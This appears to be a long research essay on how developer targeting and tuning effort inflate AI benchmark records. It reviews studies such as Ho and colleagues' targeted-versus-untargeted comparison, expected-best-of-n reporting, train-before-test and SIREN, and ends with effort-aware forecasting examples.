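Ho and colleagues call a benchmark "optimized-for" if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral has ever publicly reported a score on it. Of the 41 benchmarks they list, 26 meet this definition.

The untargeted ones tend to be newer and harder, so Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left nine targeted benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer through its screen. They compared these with the ten untargeted benchmarks that had scores for the most models. The candidates for this second group included tests of story writing, computer-aided design and the factory-building game Factorio. The comparison went as follows:

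1. Choose one benchmark as the anchor and put it in both sets, so that the two sets share a scale.
2. Estimate every model's capability from the targeted set alone, and again from the untargeted set alone.
3. Subtract the second estimate from the first and average the difference over all models.
4. Repeat with each of the other benchmarks as the anchor, and average the results.

Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the targeted set. (The paper speaks of 20 anchors, although nine and ten benchmarks make 19.) At 0.55 units a year, that is

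0.12 / 0.55 ≈ 0.22 years, or 2.6 months of progress

The paper gives a sixth of a year, or two months, which would fit a faster pace of about 0.7 units a year. Elsewhere the paper estimates a pace of 0.69 units a year since April 2024, but it does not say whether the conversion uses that estimate.

Ho and colleagues ran a permutation test to check whether chance could produce such a gap. For each anchor, they randomly split the other benchmarks into two equal sets and measured the gap between them, repeating this 100 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 across the anchors and averaged 0.22, so the result is not statistically significant.

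The result also does not show that the gap is zero. If the gaps from random divisions follow a bell curve around zero, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the gap would have had to be at least about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant. The lower figure applies if the test counts gaps in both directions. With so few benchmarks, targeting could have been worth several months of progress without the test detecting it.

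### Targeting that the test would miss

A more basic problem is that the formula estimates difficulty from the same scores. Suppose targeting helps every model equally, as though each had g extra units of capability on the targeted benchmarks. The scores there become

σ(α(C + g − D)) = σ(α(C − (D − g)))

The same models would get exactly these scores without targeting if the benchmarks were easier by g. The estimated difficulty of the benchmarks will therefore fall, and the models' estimated capabilities will stay almost unchanged. The anchor does not solve this, because it has the same scores in both sets. The test would also miss a benefit that grows in proportion to capability, since a steeper slope α can account for it. The test can detect targeting only if targeting helps some models more than these patterns allow, for instance because one company does much more of it than the others.

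The definition of targeting is also crude. A benchmark counts as targeted if a laboratory reported one score on it in a blog post, but not if a laboratory trained for it and never published the result. Outsiders can seldom check for such training because, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, the training data of the leading closed models is proprietary. A company may also prepare its models for a kind of task without targeting a particular benchmark. Google's Gemini models did better than the formula predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark with images, although none of the eight laboratories had reported a score on it. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Google puts extra work into images.

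Such preparation can raise scores on both sets and shrink the gap between them. OSWorld counts as targeted and OSUniverse does not, but both test whether a model can operate a computer's graphical interface, so training for OSWorld would probably raise OSUniverse scores too. That improvement would be real, though limited to this kind of task, and the 0.12 units would not include it.

The untargeted benchmarks were not obscure, since all the scores came from a collection kept by Epoch AI, which prioritizes external benchmarks that researchers and practitioners often refer to. Ho and colleagues left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many agents for SWE-bench Verified. Their result therefore applies to the models themselves, not to gains like those that outside developers made on ARC-AGI.

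### Which benchmarks developers highlight

A better measure of targeting would at least distinguish a benchmark that every company quotes from one that a single company mentioned once. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) provide data for this in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, records all 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

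| Number of developers or releases | Benchmarks highlighted by that many developers | Benchmarks highlighted in that many releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| More than 5 | 7.3% | 21.2% |

Only a few benchmarks were common. AIME 2025, the school mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The next most common were GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The rule that Ho and colleagues used would treat a benchmark that appeared in only one announcement as being as targeted as AIME 2025.

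To rank the benchmarks, Baack and colleagues used

popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases)

so that a company with many releases could not push its own favourite to the top. A score of this kind would let a study ask whether models do better on benchmarks the more often developers quote them, instead of dividing benchmarks into two groups.

Companies' choices also change quickly. Almost 72% of the highlighted benchmarks were no more than three years old, and 28% dated from 2025. Over the year, companies highlighted mathematics, coding and general reasoning benchmarks less often and agent benchmarks more often. Because the data cover a single year, they show how rarely companies quote most benchmarks but not how long any one stays in use. They do suggest that a list of targeted benchmarks goes out of date within a year or two. Developers also increasingly quote benchmarks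 they helped create. In the dataset, 36 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a company that then highlighted its own model's score, and more than half of those were published in 2025.

### An obscure board game

Most benchmarks outside these lists have few scores, but some researchers have deliberately built tests on tasks that developers were unlikely to have prepared for. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, for example, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game played mostly with cards in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. A model plays the opening section repeatedly and takes notes, and only its last few games count. The maximum score is 21 objectives.

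Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no improvement over 30 games. They stayed far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 objectives. Their main weakness was taking too much fatigue, which removes cards from a player's deck and shortens the game. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue points per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Giving the models a written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

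At that point, either developers had neglected the game or it was beyond the models' abilities; it could have been either. Epoch AI thought that companies had probably not made such games a priority, and that it was plausible focused training would help. But it had also tried coding tools and other agent software without much success, so a missing tool did not fully explain the weakness.

This changed in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, as Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players avoid much of the strategy, although Epoch AI's best human player had used it too. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the leading models since GPT-6 Astra have averaged above the median human player and have occasionally matched the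 best one.

Models also began to learn from practice. Epoch AI compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

Changes to the test make the size of the rise somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI first scored a model by averaging its final games, and later counted the better of the last two. Changing the point at which the software condenses a model's long history changed GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives. Generality Labs, which audited the original version, thought the set-up did not bring out the models' full ability to learn.

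Scores rose within a few months, which rules out a lasting limit of the technology, but the cause is unclear. The July report made the benchmark public, and OpenAI may have trained on similar games before or after that. Models also improved at another game, which is consistent with broader gains. Epoch AI found that models could barely beat the card game *Slay the Spire* a few months earlier. By October, they were winning more than 90% of games at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. Companies might equally have started to train on games in general, in which case an obscure game is no longer a good example of an untargeted task.

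### Domains that lag behind

Comparing whole domains, such as programming and self-driving, avoids relying on one game. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) does this with nine existing benchmarks. METR is a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a human professional would need. The underlying formula has the same shape as the one Ho and colleagues used:

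chance of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When METR had only an overall score, it assumed β = 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed on 35% of 200-minute tasks.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
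| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind software, though it was advancing at about the same pace. The OSWorld paper found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. Targeted work might well correct such a specific fault. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's code instead of looking at a picture of it, so poor clicking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In any case, Ho and colleagues list OSWorld as targeted.

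Tesla and others have worked on self-driving for many years, so neglect is unlikely to explain its slow progress. More likely, the problem is harder or involves constraints that language models do not face.

METR notes that this sample probably favours domains where AI does well, because people may create benchmarks where they expect progress in the following months. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the nine benchmarks test. In the more recent *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

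Low-resource languages, for which little text exists online, could allow a cleaner comparison. MMMLU translates the exam questions in MMLU into languages that include Spanish and Yoruba. If a model answers a question correctly in English but not in Yoruba, the failure must come from the language or a faulty translation, not from the difficulty of the subject. Models have usually scored lower in low-resource languages than in English, but the gap could reflect a shortage of text rather than a lack of developer attention, and a few weeks of tuning would not supply the missing text. Developers also target MMMLU, which was the tenth most frequent benchmark in the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied.

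### Judging research proposals

Models also do worse than experts at judging research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the researchers' preference on 77% of the 92 pairs, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5.

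With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing and more than three below the estimate for human experts.

Two other benchmarks suggest that the weakness extends beyond TASTE. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same topics and methods as people but seldom the same concrete plans. In blind comparisons with real papers, experts rated the models' proposals furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models had probably not found good directions that people had overlooked.

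In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, proposed follow-up experiments, predicted the results and chose the proposal they judged best. Their predictions were better than a simple base rate, but *rTaste* found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the first one it had written.

Neglect and difficulty are both plausible explanations here. These benchmarks are new, so developers have had little time to work on them. One commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* argued that the models had too little opportunity to think and no web search, and that the human experts had only about ten minutes per proposal. More effort might therefore raise the scores. But research judgement is also hard to train, because nobody can quickly check whether a proposal would have succeeded. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark to measure progress on such hard-to-verify tasks. Training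 on these tasks is expensive, so their difficulty gives developers a reason to neglect them.

### Freelance work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, but scores have since risen far above that.

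This would be strong evidence that progress extends well beyond the usual benchmarks if nobody had targeted the index. But Ho and colleagues would count it as targeted as soon as one of the eight laboratories reported a score on it. Readers could not tell from a published score whether the laboratory had trained its model on similar projects.

The companies also want to sell freelance work, so they have a reason to train for it whether or not they care about the index. If that training produced the rise, customers with similar projects would benefit, but the score would be weaker evidence of how well the models do other kinds of jobs.

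The 2.5% result in 2025 could have meant that agents couldn't do most such work or that nobody had prepared them for it. The rise shows that the projects were not permanently out of reach, but not how much of the improvement would have happened without preparation. A private test is a useful comparison because developers can hardly tune for tasks they have never seen. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

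The two results are compatible, since one is a share of projects and the other a pass mark. The tasks may also differ in how much background they require. A freelancer usually starts with little more than the client's instructions, while an employee knows the organisation and its earlier work. METR makes a similar distinction when it compares its time horizons with what a new hire or an outside contractor could do. Models may therefore fall short at Epoch AI because they lack that background, even if targeting did little to raise their scores on freelance projects.

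## How can progress be adjusted for effort?

Published scores cannot show an advantage that all models share, so comparing targeted and untargeted benchmarks could miss a lot. The methods below use other information, such as the scores of failed trials, questions that nobody tuned on, or new runs of old models, and each method holds one kind of effort constant.

### Report a score for every budget

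A paper usually reports the best score its authors found, but not how many settings they tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good the best score would be, on average, after any smaller number of trials:

1. Choose a range for each setting and draw combinations at random.
2. Train a model with each combination and keep every score on the validation data, including the bad ones.
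3. For each number of trials n, up to the number actually run, calculate

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

V is the score of one random trial, P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and the sum runs over all the scores v that occurred. As with the best of many teams, the best of n trials is at most v with probability P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n score below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v.

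Suppose that researchers run 20 random trials of each of two methods. The steady method scores 70% in ten trials and 72% in the other ten. The sensitive method scores 60% in twelve trials, 70% in six and 76% in two. With a budget of five trials, the sensitive method can expect

60 × 0.6^5 + 70 × (0.9^5 − 0.6^5) + 76 × (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 71.7%

| Trials | Steady method | Sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
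| 1 | 71.0% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 71.7% |
| 6 | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 73.8% |
| 20 | 72.0% | 75.3% |

The steady method is better for anyone who can run at most five trials, and the sensitive one is better for anyone who can run more. Readers could not learn this from a paper that reported only the best scores, 72% and 76%.

Dodge and colleagues found that the ranking of two programs that sort sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, changed with the number of trials. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score below about ten trials, and a neural network did above that. After 50 trials each, the best score was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. A trial took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression and 39 seconds on a graphics card for the network, so logistic regression would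 have stayed ahead for much longer if the budget had been measured in seconds.

The curve can also be read in reverse to estimate how much tuning a published score took. For a well-known system on the reading test SQuAD, the expected best score matched the published one only after 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics processor. In another paper, the new model needed about 20 trials to match its published score, while the simplest baseline needed two. With more trials, all the models in that comparison scored well above their published results.

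Adjusting a record for effort would mean comparing the old and new methods after the same number of trials, n. This requires the score of every trial, but of 50 conference papers from 2018, only 10% reported even the number of trials. The formula also assumes random search, in which trials are independent. When someone adjusts the settings by hand after each result, each trial depends on the earlier ones. Even with equal numbers of trials, the comparison can favor a popular method, because researchers know from experience which ranges of settings suit it.

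*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula's estimates are too low on average. The formula treats trials as if the same one could be drawn twice, so it gives the sensitive method only 75.3% for 20 trials, although the best of its 20 trials reached 76%. The paper's unbiased version counts only sets of n different trials. With this version, the sensitive method in the example above overtakes the other at five trials instead of six. In one of the paper's simulations, with 25 trials per method, the original formula's average estimate was higher for the weaker of two networks.

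Dodge and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that the unbiased estimator varies more from one set of trials to the next. They ran 100 trials of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of them to simulate a smaller budget. The unbiased estimator picked the weaker classifier more often than the original estimator did.

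The choice of formula probably matters less than the number of trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) shows that with 25 trials, either formula can favour one network on one sample and its rival on the next, so the paper adds a band around each curve. It calculates upper and lower limits for the distribution of a single trial's score, then raises both to the power n to get limits for the best of n trials. With 48 trials each, the bands for the language model DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor did not overlap at any budget, so the newer model's lead did not depend on tuning effort.

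### Choose on some questions and score on others

Holding the number of trials constant does not remove luck. If a team picks its best configuration on a set of questions and reports its score on those same questions, the score is still likely to be too high. The James–Stein correction described earlier addresses this bias across competing teams. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses it within one team's search, where a program tries many prompts or pipelines around a fixed language model.

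They begin by defining what a score should estimate:

θ(B) = expected score on a new question of whatever configuration a search with budget B returns

The average is taken over different samples of practice questions and the randomness of the search, so θ(B) describes the whole procedure of tuning a model and then using it, not the one prompt selected by a single search.

Their method, SIREN, estimates a closely related quantity that takes the finished search as given:

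1. Run the search on one set of questions and freeze the shortlist of configurations it produces.
2. Take a separate set of questions and split it randomly in half.
3. Score the whole shortlist on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. Score the shortlist on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

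A further calculation gives a confidence interval by reweighting the questions at random, without rerunning the expensive search.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried this with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used two search programs and four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. The usual practice is to report the winner's score on the same questions used to select it. Those scores were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the study's reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

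Most of that gap is probably not luck. The weight of each configuration is proportional to e^s, where s is its accuracy between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The reference value is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist. Few people who know which prompt did best would use one picked almost at random from the shortlist. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can include differences between reporting rules as well as errors.

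One of the alternatives tested gives a better idea of how large the winner's curse is. It picks the best configuration on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over ten splits.

| Points above SIREN's reference, on average | Winner scored on the same questions | Winner scored on the other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
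| Mathematics, DSPy search | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy search | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

By this measure, luck added about 0.7 to 0.9 points. Even this may be a slight overestimate, because choosing based on half the questions is less reliable than choosing based on all of them.

This distinction can affect whether tuning seems to have worked. The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on the mathematics questions with its default prompt. A DSPy search using 1.5 million tokens found a prompt that scored 21.4% on the questions used to select it and 21.1% on held-out halves. SIREN gave 19.3%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues count the apparent gain as a wrong conclusion, but the held-out result suggests that the chosen prompt was better than the default and that SIREN's figure is lower because it averages in weaker prompts.

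The soft weights make confidence intervals more reliable when two configurations are nearly tied. In a near tie, a few questions decide which configuration wins, so intervals are unreliable if the method picks a single winner. In a simulation of near ties, those intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% with soft weights.

Choosing the best candidate on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half is usually enough to correct a benchmark record for selection. This requires the shortlist of candidates and questions that the search never used, but a published record normally includes neither. The method doesn't remove any real gain from a longer search, or correct for questions that the underlying model saw in training.

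### Give every model the same practice

Effort can also affect a score before anyone writes prompts. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that newer models have had more training on the type of task that benchmarks use. A developer may add questions and answers to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. This is not contamination, because the model need not have seen any test questions. They consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and propose to correct for it by giving every model the same task training before the test.

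They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Reports on models from late 2023 onwards begin to mention such practices, so they divided the models at November 2023 and fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computing power used in training, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat that score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

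Every model was then trained on the same extra material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When only some of the older models received the extra training, they gained a lead over the rest similar to that of the newer models. Giving the extra training to all the models then removed that lead.

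The other experiment changed the format of the questions. On HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles), the usual software checks which answer has the highest probability under the model, as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The lead on MMLU disappeared when they removed the letters. Memorising the questions would have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

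The correction greatly reduces apparent progress. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a curve through the best accuracy at each level of computing power, once for the older models and once for all models. The area between the curves, which represents progress since November 2023, was six times smaller after the models had equal practice.

The comparison holds computing power constant, so it leaves out everything that newer models gained from using more of it. It therefore does not show that five sixths of AI progress was an illusion. The GSM8K result is also harder to interpret than the MMLU one, because training on 600,000 worked problems improves a model's mathematics as well as its familiarity with the test format. That training would erase a newer model's lead even if the lead came from knowing more mathematics.

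### What equal practice does to rankings

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, tried three learning rates each time, and kept the version that did best on validation data, which left 1,464 trained models.

Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the practice to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, the benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, which makes agreement easier, but that was equally true before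 the practice.

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from differences in preparation. After equal practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt describe as a model's potential. Potential is useful to someone who plans to train a model further, but a customer who uses it as it comes will care more about the ordinary score.

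Equal practice might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) analyses benchmarks as a game in which each developer decides how much to train for the test. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers plan, at least one of them could gain by changing its own plan. If testers give every model the same practice before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof assumes that testers can provide this practice, which requires access to each model's weights and a suitable training set.

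The method's main weakness is that it requires access to a model's weights and a training set for the benchmark. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples. The companies that hold most current records do not release their models' weights, and many newer benchmarks have no training set.

### Practice without a training set

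Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, removed the need for a training set. They use reinforcement learning in two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the form of the task.
2. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and the training rewards those that agree with the majority.

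Both stages matter. On a medical diagnosis test, a small model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement with the majority.

To check whether the gains from training on test questions carried over to other questions, Wang and Heckel trained models on 250 of the problems in MATH-500 and tested them on the other 250. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The choice of the single example used in the first stage also had little effect on the results. With conventional training on 1,000 worked solutions, by contrast, one model's score varied by more than 16 points depending on where the solutions came from.

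They applied the method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that other groups had further trained to reason. According to the papers that introduced them, these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After all the models had been given practice, the gap almost disappeared. However, models trained on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 kept a lead, which fits Hochlehnert and colleagues' earlier finding that such training brought large gains.

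Before practice, one small Llama model had a published score of 0.6% on MATH-500, compared with 50.0% for a version with further training. After practice, the first model's score rose to 40.5% and the further-trained model's fell to 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. Part of this change may not be due to practice, because the earlier scores came from the original papers and the later ones from Wang and Heckel's own tests.

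On GSM8K with a very small model, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for conventional training. The procedure does not suit programming, because two correct programs can look different and a majority vote therefore means little. It still requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

### Run old and new models on the same new test

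Outsiders can run closed models, however, as long as the company still offers them. This allows a more direct comparison, which tests old and new models together under rules fixed in advance:

1. Choose the models, and write the test questions after the last of them has finished training.
2. Fix the software, the tools, the number of attempts and the spending limit per question.
3. Give each model the same elicitation budget, for instance three days of an engineer's time and 100 trials on separate practice questions.
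4. Freeze each model's best set-up, then run it on the test questions several times and report the average.

All the models answer the same new questions, so the comparison is fair even if these are harder than the old ones. Nobody could have tuned for the new questions or leaked them, and choosing a set-up on separate questions avoids the winner's curse. The results therefore show how the models differ under equal conditions.

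The questions have to be new in substance, not just in wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes an experiment with murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning test. Training the open model Olmo 3 on solutions to the original mysteries raised its score from 66.0% to 87.1%. Training it on solutions to altered versions raised the score almost as much, to between 85.8% and 86.8%. A model that trained on old questions will therefore keep most of its advantage if a tester merely rewrites them.

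Checking whether the training data contained a test question is rarely possible. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that most developers publish no figures on how much of a test their training data contained. Finding out when a question was written is much easier.

New questions are expensive, and detecting a small difference between models requires many of them. If two models score around 60%, it takes about 2,100 questions for a gap of three points to equal two standard errors. Testers need somewhat fewer if the models tend to fail on the same questions.

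The term "equal budget" is also ambiguous. A newer model may cost more per word but need fewer attempts, so comparing models at equal spending can give a different result from comparing them at equal attempts. An old model with a short memory cannot use tools that produce long outputs, however much time an engineer spends on it. In other cases, such as FigQA, tools help the older model more. Testers should therefore report results for at least two budgets.

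ARC Prize's results for ARC-AGI-3 come close to such a comparison, because ARC Prize ran successive models on the same hidden games with the same standard software. But the games already existed when the later models were in training, and developers knew what kind of game to expect. Even completely new questions would not remove that advantage, because a model that has practised a type of task will do better on new examples of it. Only giving the models equal practice can correct for this.

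### One record through all the adjustments

| Method | Part of the record it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Expected best score at a fixed budget | Gains from running more trials | Luck in choosing the winner |
| Choosing and scoring on different questions | Luck in one team's selection | Real gains from a longer search |
| Equal practice before the test | Differences in task-specific training | Answers that a model has memorised |
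| One protocol with new questions | Contamination and unequal elicitation | Task-specific training before release |

Cedar is an invented benchmark whose record rose from 50% in 2024 to 74% in 2026. The team that set the 2024 record had run ten random trials, and the team that set the 2026 record had run 200. In this example, both teams kept all their scores, and both models are still available for testers to train. Each row below keeps the adjustments from the rows above it.

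| Measurement | 2024 model | 2026 model | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published records | 50% | 74% | 24 |
| Ten trials each | 50% | 71% | 21 |
| Set-up chosen on one half of the test, scored on the other | 49% | 69.5% | 20.5 |
| New questions, same software and elicitation budget | 53% | 66% | 13 |
| The same after equal practice | 63% | 71% | 8 |

The second team's extra 190 trials account for three points of the rise. Correcting both scores for luck reduces the rise by only half a point, because both scores fall. Correcting only the new record would have reduced it by 1.5 points.

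The new questions and the common protocol change the result most. If the new questions are as hard as the old ones, the 2024 model gains 4 points from tools that did not exist when it came out, and the 2026 model loses 3.5 because it had been exposed to some of the original test. Giving both models equal practice then helps the older one more, which cuts the rise from 13 points to 8. Little of this drop is due to higher scores leaving less room for a gap, since the rise still shrinks by a third in log-odds.

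Replacing the old model with the new one should give a gain of about 13 points on tasks like Cedar's. The 8-point figure is a better guide to the gain it might give on other tasks. Effort-adjusted progress would probably lie between these figures, because developers would have done some training for Cedar's kind of task even if attention had stayed at its 2024 level.

That estimate holds constant only the attention to Cedar. The 8 points also reflect the growing number of people and computers that the whole field used to build better models. Removing that part would require the production function, in which the value of an extra researcher is uncertain. Applying the adjustments in a different order would change how many points each one removes, but not the last row.

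## What does this change in forecasts of AI capability?

All these adjustments compare systems that already exist. A forecaster has to predict a record that nobody has set yet, and the usual method is to extend the curve. That assumes attention and tuning effort will go on changing as they have so far. It is safer to give effort its own term:

logit(next year's record) = logit(this year's record) + g + r × ln(next year's effort / this year's effort)

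Here logit(x) is the log-odds of a record x, g is the yearly gain from better general methods, and r is how strongly the record responds to effort, much like the return to research in the idea production function. The formula is rough because it assumes new people have their full effect within a year.

### An error in each direction

Take two more invented benchmarks, Dogwood and Elm, both with g = 0.3 and r = 0.5.

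Dogwood has a record of 10% and only two teams working on it. If the number of teams stays the same, two years of general progress will raise its log-odds from −2.20 to −1.60, and its record to 17%. If a prize also increases the number of teams to 64, the log-odds will rise by another 0.5 × ln 32 = 1.73, and the record will reach 53%. The forecast of 17% would then be 36 points too low because it left out the new teams, even though its estimate of general progress was correct.

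On Elm, the number of teams doubled every year, from 10 to 80, while the record rose from 13% to 50%. Each year, general progress added 0.3 to the record's log-odds and the doubling added 0.35. A forecaster who extends the curve for three more years will predict 87%, but if no more teams arrive, the record will reach only 71%.

Counting teams is not enough to correct the Elm forecast, because other values of r fit the same history. Without new teams, the record would reach 82% if r = 0.2, since general progress must then have been faster, and 52% if r = 0.9.

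### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict record scores on four benchmarks. One of the benchmarks was MATH, the collection of school contest problems from which MATH-500 comes. The record on MATH was then 6.9%.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
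| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The prizes were small, about $80 per participant for each benchmark, but better-paid forecasters also missed. Steinhardt had paid another group about $2,500 to predict what the MATH record would be in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at the 75th percentile of their forecast.

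The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They further trained PaLM, Google's general language model, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva wrote dozens or hundreds of solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer.

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With voting |
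|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest general model, without special preparation, would have beaten the old record by only two points. Mathematical training added 25 points and voting another 17. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters and one solution per problem, scored higher than a general model more than 60 times its size. With voting, it scored twice what the forecasters had expected. Far larger models already existed in 2021, so a large part of the forecasting error came from work on mathematics that nobody had yet done.

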